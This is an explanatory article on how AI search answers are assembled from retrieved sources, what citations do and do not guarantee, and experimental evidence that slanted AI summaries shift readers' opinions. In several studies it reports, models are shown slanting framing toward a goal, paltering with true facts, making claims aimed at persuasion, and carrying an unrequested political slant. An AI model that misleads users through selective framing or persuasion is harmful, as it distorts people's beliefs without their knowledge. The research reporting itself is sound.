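# How AI answers drawn from sources may shape opinion, and what citations do and do not fix

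## How does an AI system write an answer from sources?

A synthesised answer is a text that an AI system writes by combining material from several retrieved sources, usually with links to them. The best-known example is the AI Overview, which Google places at or near the top of its search results page. Google unveiled an opt-in version in May 2023, launched it in the United States a year later and had extended it to 200 countries by May 2025, according to a history by PPC Land, a trade publication on search marketing. Google's AI Mode, a conversational search page with its own tab, and chatbots that can search the web, such as ChatGPT, answer in much the same way. These systems write new text, whereas an older Google feature, the featured snippet, copied a passage word for word from a single page.

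AI answers drawn from sources may affect public opinion because people read them instead of comparing the sources themselves. Citations are usually meant to reassure readers, since anyone who doubts a sentence can open the page it cites. How much reassurance they should provide depends on how the system produces the answer.

### From question to answer

Most of these systems use retrieval-augmented generation, which means they first fetch documents and then write an answer with those documents as input. Google's guide for website owners gives the example of a user who types "how to fix a lawn that's full of weeds".

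Google's software first determines whether to write an answer. Google's *AI features and your website* explains that an AI Overview appears only when the company's systems find that it adds something to the ordinary results, and that often none appears. The share of searches that produce one varies greatly with the type of query.

If an answer is to appear, the model may rewrite the question. In what Google calls "query fan-out", the model generates several related searches and runs them at the same time. For the lawn, one search might look for the best weedkillers, another for ways to clear the weeds without chemicals, and another for ways to keep them from growing. These searches already reflect an interpretation of the question, since the user did not mention chemicals and might have been content with a lawn that is half clover. With fan-out, the model picks the sub-questions, whereas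 someone working from a list of links would look at the results, notice what was missing and search again in different words.

Google's ordinary ranking systems then fetch pages from its index. A page qualifies if it is indexed and eligible to appear with a snippet, but its owner can withdraw it. Google's *New opportunities, control and insights for website owners* announced a test of a switch that removes a site from the AI features without affecting its rank elsewhere. An answer can therefore draw on a different pool of pages than the links below it.

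The order of a ranked list of search results also steers people, and many look no further than the first few. But readers of a list can see that one result comes from a university and another from a company that sells weedkiller, and choose between them. Agnoli, Barna and colleagues (2026), who audited AI Overviews on health questions in *Does the Citation Matter?*, say that the work of selecting and evaluating sources has shifted from the user to Gemini, Google's language model.

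The system selects information from the pages it retrieves. A page about herbicides might begin with a warning to keep pets off treated grass and end by recommending a product, and the answer can include the recommendation but omit the warning. A person who scrolled down the page to the recommendation would at least have had a chance to see the warning.

The model then writes the answer, choosing the order of the points, how confident each one sounds, and whether to mention that the sources disagree. These choices are part of framing, which is the emphasis, order and wording used to present facts. If one page recommends spraying first and another recommends mowing higher and reseeding, the model can present both as options, merge them into a single plan, or leave one out. A reader with both pages open would see the disagreement and have to weigh it. The model was also trained on plenty of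 text about lawns, and nothing in the method guarantees that every sentence comes from the retrieved pages.

According to Google, its models "identify more supporting web pages" while generating a response, which widens the set of links displayed. A link may therefore lead to a page that agrees with a sentence in the response but was not its source. With a plain list of search results, readers don't face this uncertainty because they get the information from the page itself.

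Finally, the system displays the answer. The Overviews that Agnoli and colleagues collected averaged 283 words, and those with any citations had 8.5 sources on average. Readers would have to open eight or nine pages to check everything, but they can accept the answer without opening any. With a list of links, most questions required opening at least one page.

### What can go right or wrong

An answer written this way can succeed in one respect and fail in another, so separate terms are useful. Grounding means basing an answer on retrieved documents instead of on the model's training alone. Support means that a statement's claim appears on the cited page. Citation faithfulness means that the model drew on the page it cites when writing the sentence, rather than attaching the citation afterwards. Accuracy means that a statement is true, whatever its citation. Fair coverage means that the answer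 as a whole reflects the weight of the evidence, including findings that complicate its main point.

Suppose a user asks whether vinegar kills dandelions, and a search finds four pages. A gardening blog claims that vinegar kills them for good. Three university pages report that it burns the leaves but the root grows back. Suppose the universities are right. The five properties then differ as follows.

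| What the system does | Grounding | Support | Citation faithfulness | Accuracy | Fair coverage |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Takes "vinegar kills dandelions for good" from the blog and links to the blog | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| Produces the same sentence from training alone, then adds the link to the blog | No | Yes | No | No | No |
| Takes "vinegar burns the leaves, but the root grows back" from a university page and links to the blog | Yes | No | No | Yes | Yes |
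| Takes "vinegar burns dandelion leaves" from a university page, links to that page and leaves out the regrowth | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |

A reader who follows the link can check only whether the page supports the answer. Judging accuracy requires other knowledge of dandelions, and judging coverage requires the pages that the answer did not use. Citation faithfulness is even harder to judge, because the first two answers in the table look identical on the screen.

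Writers on the subject do not use these words consistently. Google uses "grounding" as another name for retrieval-augmented generation, while Agnoli and colleagues use it to mean support, as defined above. Agnoli and colleagues measure support and accuracy separately, checking statements against the cited pages in one analysis and grading answers against criteria written by physicians in another. The distinction matters in one of their cases, where a parent asked whether to call a doctor after a child had bumped their head. The Overview included an instruction to keep the child awake. None of the cited pages gave that instruction, so it lacked support, but this does not show whether it was good advice.

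### WebGPT and its makers' warnings

An early reason for making a model cite its sources had more to do with training the model than with informing the public. *WebGPT* (Nakano, Hilton and colleagues, 2021) describes a system built at OpenAI that answered open-ended questions, mostly from a Reddit forum where people ask for simple explanations. The researchers gave GPT-3, a language model of the time, a text-only web browser. At each step the model received a written summary of where it was and issued one command: run a search on Bing, follow a link, scroll, find a phrase, or quote an extract from the page. Quoting saved the extract along with the page's title and domain name. When browsing ended, the model used the saved extracts to write its answer to the question. A caveat it had not quoted could appear in the answer only if the model had learned it in earlier training.

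WebGPT learned to answer questions using a web browser by imitating about 6,000 demonstrations recorded by contractors. Contractors also made about 21,500 comparisons between pairs of answers, which the researchers used to train a second model to predict which answer a person would prefer. The best version of WebGPT wrote 64 answers to each question and kept the one with the highest predicted preference. Human judges preferred its answers to the demonstrators' own 56% of the time. When the references were removed from its answers, judges preferred them to the highest-voted Reddit answers 69% of the time.

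References made the comparisons practical. Checking whether an arbitrary claim is true can take expertise and hours of research, and two careful people may still disagree. Checking whether a claim follows from a quoted passage is much easier, and the procedure can be written down clearly. Nakano and colleagues therefore asked contractors to judge whether each claim was supported, meaning backed by a reliable reference or common knowledge, and did not require them to do independent research. They also expected references to benefit users, since anyone could follow up the sources. But the contractors checked only support, which the researchers used as a stand-in for accuracy.

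An answer can match its source and still be false when the source is unreliable. Asked whether a person who dreams of something and makes a wish will succeed, WebGPT answered that the power of thought can make a wish come true. GPT-3, without a browser and under a prompt that encouraged caution, answered that it had no comment. Nakano and colleagues chose this example to illustrate a failure in which WebGPT quotes from unreliable sources. Across the whole test, which is built around popular misconceptions, WebGPT was truthful more often than GPT-3.

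WebGPT made fewer false statements than GPT-3, but its answers also looked more authoritative, partly because of the citations. Its developers feared that this would combine with automation bias, the well-documented tendency to defer to automated systems, and lead people to rely on the answers too much. They had no data on readers, so this was a prediction.

They also warned that WebGPT usually accepted the assumptions built into a question and seemed to be influenced by its stance, which could strengthen what a user already believed. To test this, they took 20 conspiracy theories and common misconceptions and wrote a sceptical, a neutral and an affirming question about each, such as "When did the moon landing happen?" and "Why did the government fake the moon landing?" Affirming questions tended to draw inaccurate answers more often, though the sample was too small for a firm conclusion.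 They found no clear effect on whether the answer took the side of the question. All the models rejected the false beliefs more often than they endorsed them, and the larger models did so more.

Some slants appeared without prompting. Nakano and colleagues collected 64 answers to the question "What does a wedding look like?" and found the word "America" or "American" in 20 of them. Only four focused on another named culture.

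The WebGPT paper concluded overall that references are "far from a panacea", chiefly because the training rewarded references that raters would find convincing, whether or not they represented the evidence fairly. WebGPT is five years old and far weaker than current models, so its error rates are only of historical interest. The paper's warnings concern WebGPT's basic design, which current products share. These systems retrieve sources, select material from them, write an answer and cite the sources.

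### How many people see these answers

WebGPT was a research system, but its successors have a very large audience. Google reported that AI Overviews passed 2.5 billion monthly users in June 2026, according to EconoTimes' *Google's AI Overviews Exceed 2.5 Billion Monthly Search Users* (2026), and PPC Land puts AI Mode above one billion. A monthly count does not distinguish people who saw one Overview from people who read several a day. AI Mode still has a modest share of searches, 6.8% in October data from the analytics firm Similarweb, according to Goodwin's *Google AI Mode usage jumps 478%, driven by AI Overviews* (2026).

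Surveys give a better idea of how often people notice such answers. The Pew Research Center, a nonpartisan American polling organisation, surveyed 5,166 US adults in late August 2026, and 77% said they saw AI summaries in search results at least sometimes (Eddy, 2026, *Americans Increasingly Say They See AI Summaries in Search Results*). The share who said they saw them often or extremely often rose from 45% in 2025 to 59% in 2026. Eddy cautions that the summaries may have become more common, people may have become better at noticing them, or both.

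People can see a summary without reading it. In February 2026, Pew asked a different sample of 5,119 adults whether they ever read the AI summaries at the top of search results, and 60% said yes, 30% said no, and 10% were not sure (Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues, 2026, *Americans and AI 2026*). About half of the same sample used chatbots, and about four in ten used them to search for information.

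The results are similar in other countries. The Reuters Institute for the Study of Journalism at Oxford surveyed people in nine countries, including Argentina and Japan, for its 2026 report on generative AI and news. Simon (2026), a co-author of the report, summarizes the main results in *AI is becoming an information gateway*. 57% of respondents had seen or engaged with an AI-generated search answer in the previous week, and 38% had used generative AI to get information, up from 24% in 2025 and 11% in 2024.

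News is a partial exception. *The Share of Americans Who Get News From AI Chatbots* (Haner, 2026) reports that in Pew's August survey, only 15% of US adults got news from chatbots at least sometimes, up from 9% a year earlier, and 65% never did. *How Americans Use Search Engines to Get News* (Reed, 2026) reports that far more people in the same survey, seven in ten, got news from search engines at least sometimes. Many people therefore probably see synthesised answers about current affairs on a search results page, without having decided to consult an AI system.

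## Does reading such an answer change people's opinions?

In experiments, people who read a one-sided AI summary report opinions somewhat closer to its side than people who do not. *AI summaries in online search influence users' attitudes* (Xu, Dash and colleagues, 2025) tested this most directly, on 2,004 American adults in April 2025. The researchers preregistered the experiment, publishing their hypotheses and planned analysis before collecting the data.

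### An experiment with mock search pages

Each participant looked at a mock results page for a question such as "what should i know about raw milk?" The other topics were fluoride in drinking water, artificial sweeteners and genetically modified food. Every page had 12 results in random order, each with a headline, a short extract and an invented web address. Four results described benefits, four described harms and four were neutral.

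A control group of 396 people saw only these results. The other participants also saw a summary of about 100 words, labelled "AI Overview", at the top or in the middle of the page. GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, wrote each summary from the results and was instructed to highlight either the benefits or the harms. The summary in favour of raw milk listed probiotic bacteria, protection against allergies, immune support and intact nutrients. It left out *E. coli*, which was mentioned in the results on the same page.

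The control group therefore had the same facts in front of them. What the summary added was emphasis, repetition and the AI label.

Participants then rated the product or practice on three 6-point scales, from bad to good, harmful to beneficial, and foolish to wise. Their attitude score was the average of the three ratings. They also used one 6-point scale each to report how likely they were to consume the product and how much they supported a related policy, such as restricting the sale of raw milk.

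The table gives the attitude shift, which is the difference in stated opinion between people who read a summary and comparable people who did not. It also gives the same difference for intentions and policy views. Positive numbers are shifts toward the benefit side, and negative numbers toward the harm side. Cohen's d is the difference between two groups' averages divided by the standard deviation, and researchers conventionally call a value of 0.2 small.

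| Outcome | Summary of benefits, compared with no summary | Summary of harms, compared with no summary |
|---|---|---|
| Attitude | +0.375 (d = 0.25) | −0.398 (d = −0.27) |
| Intention | +0.146 (not significant) | −0.347 (d = −0.21) |
| Policy support | +0.063 (not significant) | −0.340 (d = −0.23) |

The control group's average attitude was 3.43, just below the midpoint of the scale. A shift of 0.375 would result if three in eight readers moved up one point and the rest did not move, but we can't tell from the averages whether that happened or many people moved a little. Two readers who saw opposite summaries of the same 12 results would differ by 0.77 points on average, or about half a standard deviation.

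Xu and colleagues conclude that the summaries changed intentions and policy support as well as attitudes. They base this on joint tests of whether the two kinds of summary, taken together, made any difference. Those tests were clearly significant, but in separate comparisons only the summaries of harms differed significantly from the control. This doesn't show that warnings persuade people more than recommendations do, because a direct comparison found no significant difference between the sizes of the two effects for any of the three outcomes.

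The joint tests were also a change from the preregistered plan, which was to make simpler comparisons between pairs of groups. The researchers chose the joint tests later and adjusted them for topic, familiarity and trust in AI. They had asked about familiarity and trust after participants saw the page, so the page could have influenced those answers. This hardly matters for attitudes, because the unadjusted averages differ from the control by 0.38 points in each direction. The pattern also held when the researchers excluded 387 people who misremembered whether their page had a summary.

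Placement had a weaker effect. In the joint test, attitudes moved further when the summary was at the top of the page, but again only the summaries of harms showed a significant difference on their own. Readers who saw a harms summary at the top had attitude scores 0.255 points lower than readers who saw it in the middle. Placement made no significant difference to intentions or policy support. Summaries in the middle still seem to have had some influence, since average attitudes were 3.74 for benefits and 3.17 for harms, with the control group in between.

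### Familiarity and trust in AI

Summaries of benefits moved attitudes and intentions more among people who knew little about the topic. Xu and colleagues suggest that arguments can change someone's mind more when they are unfamiliar. But familiarity with the topic made little difference to the effect of summaries of harms.

In some comparisons, the summaries had more effect on people who trusted AI more. Summaries of benefits shifted attitudes significantly only among people who scored above about 3.4 on a 6-point scale of trust in AI. With summaries of harms, trust made no difference to the effect on attitudes, but people who trusted AI more showed larger effects on intentions and policy support. These exploratory analyses covered many combinations of outcome and summary, and the researchers followed up some results that were only marginally significant, so the details could easily change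 in another sample.

*AI-Supported Information Seeking* (2026), a later preregistered experiment, tested AI search answers slanted for or against ranked-choice voting, an electoral system in which voters rank the candidates. The slant strongly affected attitudes, and a flattering tone had a smaller effect of its own. People who had already come across ranked-choice voting were less affected, which supports the earlier finding on familiarity. But prior trust in AI made people less susceptible to the slant, whereas Xu and colleagues had found that trusting people changed their opinions more.

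Differences in measurement may explain the conflict. *AI-Supported Information Seeking* separates trust in AI from the "machine heuristic", the rule of thumb that machines are more objective or accurate than people, and reports that this belief did make people more susceptible. Xu and colleagues asked about trusting AI to provide accurate information, and the answers could reflect some of both. They also asked after people had read the summary, so readers who found it convincing might have reported more trust for that reason. For now, the evidence that people are more open to influence on unfamiliar topics is better than the evidence about trust.

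### Snippets, podcasts and direct comments

Short answers at the top of a search page changed people's opinions before AI wrote them. *Investigating the Influence of Featured Snippets on User Attitudes* (Bink, Schwarz and colleagues, 2023) examined the copied extracts that Google showed before it introduced AI summaries. Its 182 participants had neutral or mild views on one of three questions: whether obesity is a disease, whether intellectual property rights should exist, and whether students should have to wear uniforms.

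Each participant saw a page with a snippet for or against the statement, followed by nine ordinary results that alternated between the sides. They could click on any result to read the page. On average, on a 7-point scale, people who saw a snippet in favour moved 0.55 points toward agreement, and people who saw one against moved 0.28 points toward disagreement. The difference between the groups gives a Cohen's d of 0.70.

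This figure isn't directly comparable with the much smaller 0.25 for AI summaries, because Bink and colleagues compared people who saw opposite snippets and had no group that saw none. The comparable figure for AI summaries is the gap of about half a standard deviation between people who read about benefits and people who read about harms. The participants in the snippet experiment also had no strong views beforehand, which probably made them easier to persuade. The experiments therefore give no reason to think that AI summaries are more or less persuasive than snippets.

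Snippets may also have influenced the reasons people gave. The researchers sorted arguments into seven types, such as moral, economic and legal. Among 99 participants who had not already used the type in their snippet, 32% used it afterwards. The researchers compared this with the one in seven (about 14%) expected if people picked types at random. But some types come to mind more readily than others on a given topic, and the other results on the page could have supplied the same argument, so the 32% is weaker evidence of influence than the change in attitudes.

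For a TU Delft master's thesis, *How do AI-generated Podcasts Influence the Opinions of Users on Debated Topics?*, Wang (2025) assigned 324 people to a search results page, an AI summary or an AI-made podcast. The content supported a statement, opposed it or balanced both sides. Attitudes generally moved in the direction of the slant in all three formats, and the formats did not differ significantly. With nine groups of about 36 people each, the study could have missed a moderate difference. Still, the results suggest that a slanted answer persuades largely through its content, and that an AI summary is no more persuasive than a list of links with the same slant.

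The follow-up study, *From SERPs to Sound* (Wang, He and colleagues, 2026), gave 483 people both a search results page and a podcast, in either order, on topics from mobile phone radiation to abortion. The researchers recorded attitudes before, between and after the two. About 41% ended with the attitude they had started with, a quarter held their original view more strongly, and about 17% had switched to the opposite view.

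The paper's main claim is that hearing the podcast first changed attitudes more, with a very small effect (d = 0.10). The analysis doesn't really support this, because the number behind the claim describes a difference in attitudes before anyone had read or heard anything. Wang and colleagues note that their tests of whether order affected later attitude change were not significant.

Their results on slant are more useful. People who began with a supportive podcast became 0.64 points more favourable, on a 7-point scale, than people who began with a balanced one. People who heard an opposing podcast after an opposing results page became 0.51 points less favourable over that stage than people who had balanced versions. Reading a slanted results page first produced no significant shift, even though the page included an AI overview.

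One likely reason is that the results page was only mildly slanted. It contained results from both sides, but their order favoured one. The researchers asked a model for a short overview of the ten results without telling it to favour a side, so the overview may well have been balanced. For the podcasts, they told the software which sources to focus on. Only two of the eight comparisons were significant, and neither by a wide margin, so this is only weak evidence that the instruction matters.

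### Detail and tone

The way an answer is written also affects how much people change their beliefs. In *How AI Responses Shape User Beliefs*, Wu, Jobanputra and colleagues (2025) gave 304 American adults 24 statements each, half of them factual claims and half opinions from a Reddit debating forum. Participants rated their belief in each statement on a slider from 0 to 100, read a short AI response, and then rated their belief again.

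On matters of opinion, the AI took the participant's side in half of the cases and the opposite side in the other half. Participants' agreement with it rose from 50.0% to 65.2%. On factual claims, the AI was always right, though participants didn't know this, and their accuracy rose from 63.3% to 80.0%. Participants were about as willing to shift their opinions toward a side chosen at random as they were to correct their factual mistakes.

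The researchers varied the tone between hedged, neutral and emphatic, using words such as "might" or "undoubtedly". Beliefs moved 10.6 points toward the AI's position after hedged responses, 15.6 after neutral ones and 13.2 after emphatic ones. Compared with the hedged tone, only the neutral tone made people significantly more likely to switch sides. The model also wrote in the neutral tone when given no instructions about confidence.

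More detailed responses also shifted people's opinions more. In this experiment, the detailed responses had at least two citations, two facts and two statistics, while the shorter ones had one citation, one fact and at most one statistic. Because all three increased together, the experiment cannot separate the effect of citations from that of facts and statistics.

People with weaker initial beliefs moved more, which fits the experiments on unfamiliar topics and mild views. In 19.3% of cases, however, participants moved away from the AI's position. Some of them had misread which side it was on, and the share falls to 12.2% when measured against the position they thought it had taken.

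These were direct comments on a statement, with no search results around them. Participants were asked to reconsider in light of the response and could see their earlier answer on the slider. This encourages people to adjust their answers, so the shifts may be larger than for someone reading an answer for their own purposes.

### Why might a summary persuade?

People often rely on mental shortcuts, which psychologists call heuristics, instead of weighing every argument. A summary is a convenient shortcut because it replaces a dozen conflicting results with a few points and a single message. Xu and colleagues also expected two effects of position: anchoring, the tendency to rely too heavily on the first piece of information received, and primacy, the tendency to remember best what came first.

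Their experiment tests these ideas only in part. The stronger effect of summaries at the top fits anchoring, but a summary at the top is also easier to notice. Between 77% and 78% of people with a summary at the top said they had noticed and read it, against 72% to 75% of those with one in the middle. That gap could be chance, but to separate order from attention, an experiment would have to make sure everyone read the summary and vary only when they read it. Anchoring on the first item also cannot easily explain the shifts among people whose summary was halfway down the page. The snippet experiment cannot separate order from attention either, because the snippet was always both first and highlighted.

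Repetition could produce the same results. Someone shown a summary of raw milk's benefits saw those claims twice on one page and the harms only once. Wang describes an earlier experiment by Draws and colleagues on slanted search rankings. The order of the results did not appear to explain the change in attitudes, but exposure to the majority view might have. Testing a summary that repeated both sides, or a second copy of the four favourable results, would have helped distinguish repetition from anchoring.

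The evidence on mental shortcuts is mixed. Bink and colleagues did not find that people who spent less time on the page were easier to influence, as would be expected if haste were the main cause. Participants who searched for longer took up the snippet's type of argument in 38.0% of cases and quicker ones in 26.5%, a difference that was not significant. Many wrote thoughtful comments, and one doubted that the snippet came from a reputable source. However, only 17.6% looked beyond the page by clicking on a result.

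The effect of detail in the experiment by Wu and colleagues may have arisen because people weighed the additional evidence, or because they took numbers and sources as a sign of quality. None of these experiments compared an AI summary with the same text under a human editor's name, so how much the AI label contributed is also unknown.

### From mock pages to real searches

Xu and colleagues told the model which side to take, so their result shows how readers respond to a slanted summary. It doesn't show how often real summaries are slanted, or whether models slant them without being told to. A real answer about raw milk might mention both the bacteria and the alleged benefits, and readers' opinions could then shift less or not at all. It matters less that the study used GPT-4o, which newer models have long since overtaken, although a more capable model might write a more persuasive summary.

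The mock pages also lacked much of what people use to judge information. The web addresses were fictitious, so readers could not favour a public health agency over an unknown site, and the links did not work. The summaries had no citations, so the experiment does not show whether links to sources would have made readers more careful or more willing to believe. Xu and colleagues later ran a study with clickable results, which was under review when they reported this one.

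Working links might make less difference than one would expect. In early 2026, Agarwal and Sen recruited over 1,000 people and used a browser extension to remove AI Overviews from Google for a random subset. Over two weeks, Overviews reduced clicks on ordinary results by 39.8%, mainly when they appeared at the top of the page. Many real readers evidently stop at the summary, as the participants in the mock experiment had to. Agarwal and Sen report on clicks and satisfaction, but not on what people came to believe. Researchers could use the same method to study opinions under natural conditions by adding questions about the topics participants searched for.

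Participants in the mock experiment also had different motivations from real searchers. They did not choose their question, and they spent an average of about a minute and a half on the page because they were paid to look at it. Someone deciding what milk to give a child might read more critically, and someone idly curious might barely glance at the summary. Real searchers also phrase questions in ways that reflect what they already think. The experiment did not record opinions beforehand, so it cannot show whether the summaries changed the minds of convinced people or mainly swayed the undecided.

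Finally, all the outcomes are survey answers. Some participants may have rated raw milk according to what the page seemed to imply, without changing their own view. Even the answers about intentions were only predictions, and nobody checked what participants later bought or drank.

### Do the shifts last?

Xu, Bink, Wu, Wang and their colleagues all measured opinions in the same session as the reading. In the experiment with AI summaries, half the participants finished everything, including the questionnaire, in under five minutes. A shift in opinion measured that soon after reading could fade within the hour.

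Studies of other kinds of AI persuasion have measured whether the effects last. *AI Weakens, But Does Not Strengthen, Political Attitudes* describes a preregistered experiment in which 1,968 people had a personalised conversation with GPT-4, an older OpenAI model, about issues such as housing and immigration. Conversations designed to weaken people's views made them less confident in those views for up to 21 days, while those designed to strengthen views had no detectable effect. *When Information Affects Attitudes* reports that AI-written counterarguments weakened the beliefs they addressed, and that the effects were still present a week later.

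These studies show that a single encounter with AI-written text can have effects lasting weeks. However, a conversation lets the model respond to a person's own reasons, and a counterargument addresses a belief the person is known to hold. A search summary does neither, and people may read it for only a few seconds. But they may see similar summaries each time they return to a topic, and none of these experiments tested repeated exposure.

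## Can an accurate answer still tilt opinion?

An answer can favour one side even if every statement in it is true and correctly cited, because whoever writes it still chooses which facts to include and how to frame them.

### Two answers from the same six findings

Suppose a city stops charging for its buses, and researchers publish six findings about the policy, each on a separate web page.

| Encouraging findings | Discouraging findings |
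|---|---|
| Bus trips rose by 30% | Car traffic did not fall |
| Low-income households save $400 a year on average | The city spends $40 million a year to replace the fares |
| Journeys are quicker because nobody stops to pay | Buses are more crowded at rush hour |

A user asks two AI systems whether free buses work. The first one answers:

> Free buses have proved popular. Bus trips jumped by 30%, and low-income households now save $400 a year on average. Journeys are quicker too, because nobody stops to pay. The city replaces the lost fares from its budget.

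The second one answers:

> Free buses have failed to reduce car traffic. They cost the city $40 million a year, and passengers face more crowded buses at rush hour. Bus trips did rise by 30%.

Even if every sentence links to pages that support it, the first answer still omits the findings on car traffic and crowding, and the second omits the savings and the quicker journeys. Both mention the cost, but only the second gives the figure. Each answer opens with the best point for its side and leaves the other side until last. Bus trips "jumped" in one answer and "did rise" in the other, and "failed to reduce" suggests that the city was trying to cut car traffic, which may never have been the aim.

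Giving all six findings equal space could also mislead. The finding on car traffic might come from two years of traffic counts across the city, and the one on crowding from interviews with 50 passengers. An answer that treats them alike makes the weaker evidence look as good as the stronger. This error is called false balance, and counting points on each side doesn't prevent it. The writer has to judge how strong each finding is and how much it matters, and people who agree on all six facts may still disagree about whether the savings justify the cost.

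### Changing the impression without dropping facts

*JANUS* (Giannouris, Kabir and Ananiadou, 2026) describes a similar exercise with real models. The researchers prepared 160 hypothetical scenarios, each with three facts in favour of a decision and three against it. Twelve model configurations, including versions of GPT-5.4 and DeepSeek v4, summarised each set of facts twice, once when asked for a plain summary to help with the decision and once when given a role in an institution and a goal, such as increasing enrolment. The researchers did not tell the models to hide or distort anything in pursuit of the goal.

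Models given a goal still included 98.9% of the favourable facts and 98.5% of the unfavourable ones, almost the same as without a goal, but they changed the order and wording. Across all pairings of a favourable fact with an unfavourable one, the share with the favourable fact first rose by an average of about 11 percentage points. The researchers also scored the wording of each mention as 1 if it helped the goal, 0 if it was neutral and −1 if it hurt the goal. Writing "just $8,900" for a maximum cost of $8,900 would score 1. The average score rose by 0.20, equivalent to one mention in five going from neutral to favourable.

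The result on wording is less certain because a small language model did the scoring, and tone is harder to judge than order. The change was largest in media, workplace and financial scenarios and, for most models, close to zero in legal ones.

These results are most relevant to a chatbot run by an organisation with something to sell or promote. A general search engine may have no such instruction, but the model's training could still slant its answers.

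### A slant that nobody asked for

Researchers use the term latent bias for a slant in a model's output that nobody requested. *How latent and prompting biases in AI-generated historical narratives influence opinions* (Shu, Karell and colleagues, 2026) tested whether this bias affects readers. In a preregistered experiment, 1,912 American participants read summaries of two events. One was the Seattle General Strike of 1919, when 65,000 workers stopped work for several days. The other was a 1968 campaign by student groups for courses on the histories and cultures of students of colour.

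Participants read either text from Wikipedia or one of three kinds of summary by GPT-4o. For the default version, the researchers told the model to act as a historian and teacher. For the other two, they used survey data to give it liberal or conservative opinions. All the AI summaries were factually accurate. Participants then answered questions on related issues, such as whether strikes are appropriate and whether school curricula should advance social justice. The researchers scored the answers from 1 (extremely conservative) to 5 (extremely liberal).

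| Text | Mean opinion | Difference from Wikipedia | Where the difference was significant |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wikipedia | 3.47 | | |
| GPT-4o, default | 3.57 | +0.10 (d = 0.14) | Overall, but not among liberals, moderates or conservatives separately |
| GPT-4o, liberal framing | 3.67 | +0.21 (d = 0.28) | Overall and in all three groups |
| GPT-4o, conservative framing | 3.36 | −0.11 (d = −0.13) | Overall, but among the three groups only for conservatives |

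The default summaries shifted the average by a tenth of a point, equivalent to one reader in ten moving one step along the scale. Shu and colleagues describe this as a shift from a moderate stance towards a somewhat liberal one, which makes it sound larger than it is.

It is also the least secure of the three results. The difference was not significant among liberals, moderates or conservatives alone. That could be because small effects are harder to detect in smaller groups, but a Bayesian analysis found moderate evidence of no effect in each group. The liberal framing had a much more consistent effect, moving all three groups by about 0.2 points.

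The conservative framing may have worked only on conservatives because people resist information that conflicts with their views, but that would not explain why liberal summaries moved conservatives. Shu and colleagues suggest another explanation: the conservative instructions conflicted with the model's own slant and produced less effective text.

The choice of events probably mattered. Dolan (2026) reports in *Relying on AI chatbots for historical facts can influence your political beliefs* that Karell expected a short summary might have no effect. Karell thinks the experiment found an effect because few people knew about these events, and that summaries of the September 11 attacks would probably have changed nothing. This fits the earlier evidence that AI summaries have more influence on unfamiliar topics.

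Two events are a small sample, but the researchers also had GPT-4o summarise a wide range of similar events, including anti-union protests and race riots. Its default summaries again tended to have a liberal framing, even without the instruction to act as a historian. Other models may have a different slant or none, and a system that writes from several retrieved pages may also take on their slant.

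### Is Wikipedia a neutral baseline?

The experiment compares GPT-4o with Wikipedia, so it can't show which is closer to neutral. GPT-4o may have leaned left while Wikipedia was fair, Wikipedia may have leaned right while GPT-4o was fair, or both may have leaned left, with GPT-4o leaning further. Wikipedia readers averaged 3.47, above the midpoint of the scale, but this doesn't show which is right, because they may have already held such views. A group that read nothing would have shown whether the Wikipedia text moved opinion, but even a perfectly fair account of a strike might change what people think about strikes.

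There are still good reasons to use Wikipedia as the comparison. Its policy requires articles to represent published views in proportion to their prominence in reliable sources, and people who disagree can edit the text and argue about it in public. Many people would also read Wikipedia if they did not ask a chatbot, so the experiment gives useful evidence of how opinions might change if they switched to GPT-4o.

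Comparing the two deliberately slanted summaries avoids the problem because the result does not depend on one's view of Wikipedia. Their readers' opinions differed by 0.31 points, so framing alone can apparently move opinions even when the facts are right.

### Persuading people with facts

Supplying many facts is one of the most effective ways for an AI system to persuade. *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, *Science*, December 2025) reports three experiments with 76,977 British adults. Participants discussed one of 707 political issues with one of 19 models instructed to change their minds. The researchers compared eight strategies, including storytelling and appeals to moral values.

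The most persuasive strategy was to present facts and evidence, which moved opinions by 10.6 points on a 100-point scale, compared with 8.3 points when the instruction was simply to be as persuasive as possible. Across the strategies, each additional checkable claim in a conversation was associated with about 0.3 points more persuasion. The number of claims explained 44% of the variation in persuasive effect across all experimental conditions. The researchers did not set the number of claims directly, so something else that came with more claims, such as more specific arguments, may account for part of the association.

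A model with web search rated 81% of the claims as accurate, and its ratings agreed well with those of professional fact-checkers. But the more persuasive settings tended to produce less accurate claims. With instructions to focus on information, one version of GPT-4o made more than 25 checkable claims per conversation, compared with fewer than 10 under other instructions, and the share rated accurate was 62% rather than 78%.

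Hackenburg and colleagues found some evidence that people do not find false claims more convincing. When they told one model to use made-up information, it made more false claims but did not become significantly more persuasive. They also found no link between the number of inaccurate claims and persuasion after accounting for the total number of claims. Falsehoods therefore look like a by-product of producing so many claims. If so, a system that listed only true facts for one side could be just as persuasive.

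Search answers are usually single texts rather than conversations. In the same experiments, a conversation was 41% to 52% more persuasive than a 200-word message. Those figures imply that the message alone still moved opinions by about 7 points. However, it was written to persuade, unlike most search answers.

Another experiment tested more directly whether true claims can lead people to a false conclusion. In *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026) asked people to name a conspiracy theory they were unsure about and discuss it with GPT-4o. When the model was told to argue for the theory, belief rose by 11.9 points out of 100. When it also had to use only accurate and truthful arguments, belief rose by 4.6 points.

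The restriction helped, partly because the model did not argue for the theory in about 15% of these conversations. But it did not remove the effect, even though an automated fact-check rated about nine in ten of the theories as false. About 6% of the model's claims were false, but these don't seem to explain the remaining effect, because belief rose by 5.1 points in the quarter of conversations with the most accurate claims. Costello and colleagues conclude that the truth of each claim may be a poor guide to the truth of the conclusion the claims support.

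Using true statements to mislead is called paltering. *Machine Bullshit* (2025), which classifies misleading text by language models, defines paltering as intentional, but an unintentionally slanted summary can also give readers a false impression. Paltering without also making false statements may be uncommon when lying is an option. In *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (2026), people and models tried to persuade others, sometimes of wrong answers, and used misleading statements without any false ones in only 51 of 3,563 conversations. The judges agreed less about which statements were misleading than about anything else they labelled, so they could have missed some.

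### Changes of tone in news and reviews

Summaries written without any instruction to persuade often differ in tone from their sources. Pastorino and Moosavi (2025), in *Frame In, Frame Out*, examined 15,499 one-sentence summaries of BBC articles by 27 systems. For one article, the human-written summary said that, according to a study, shops in South Africa had sold donkey, water buffalo and goat meat as burgers and sausages. One system's summary described "a growing scandal". Both fit the facts, but the word "scandal" also signals how readers should feel about them.

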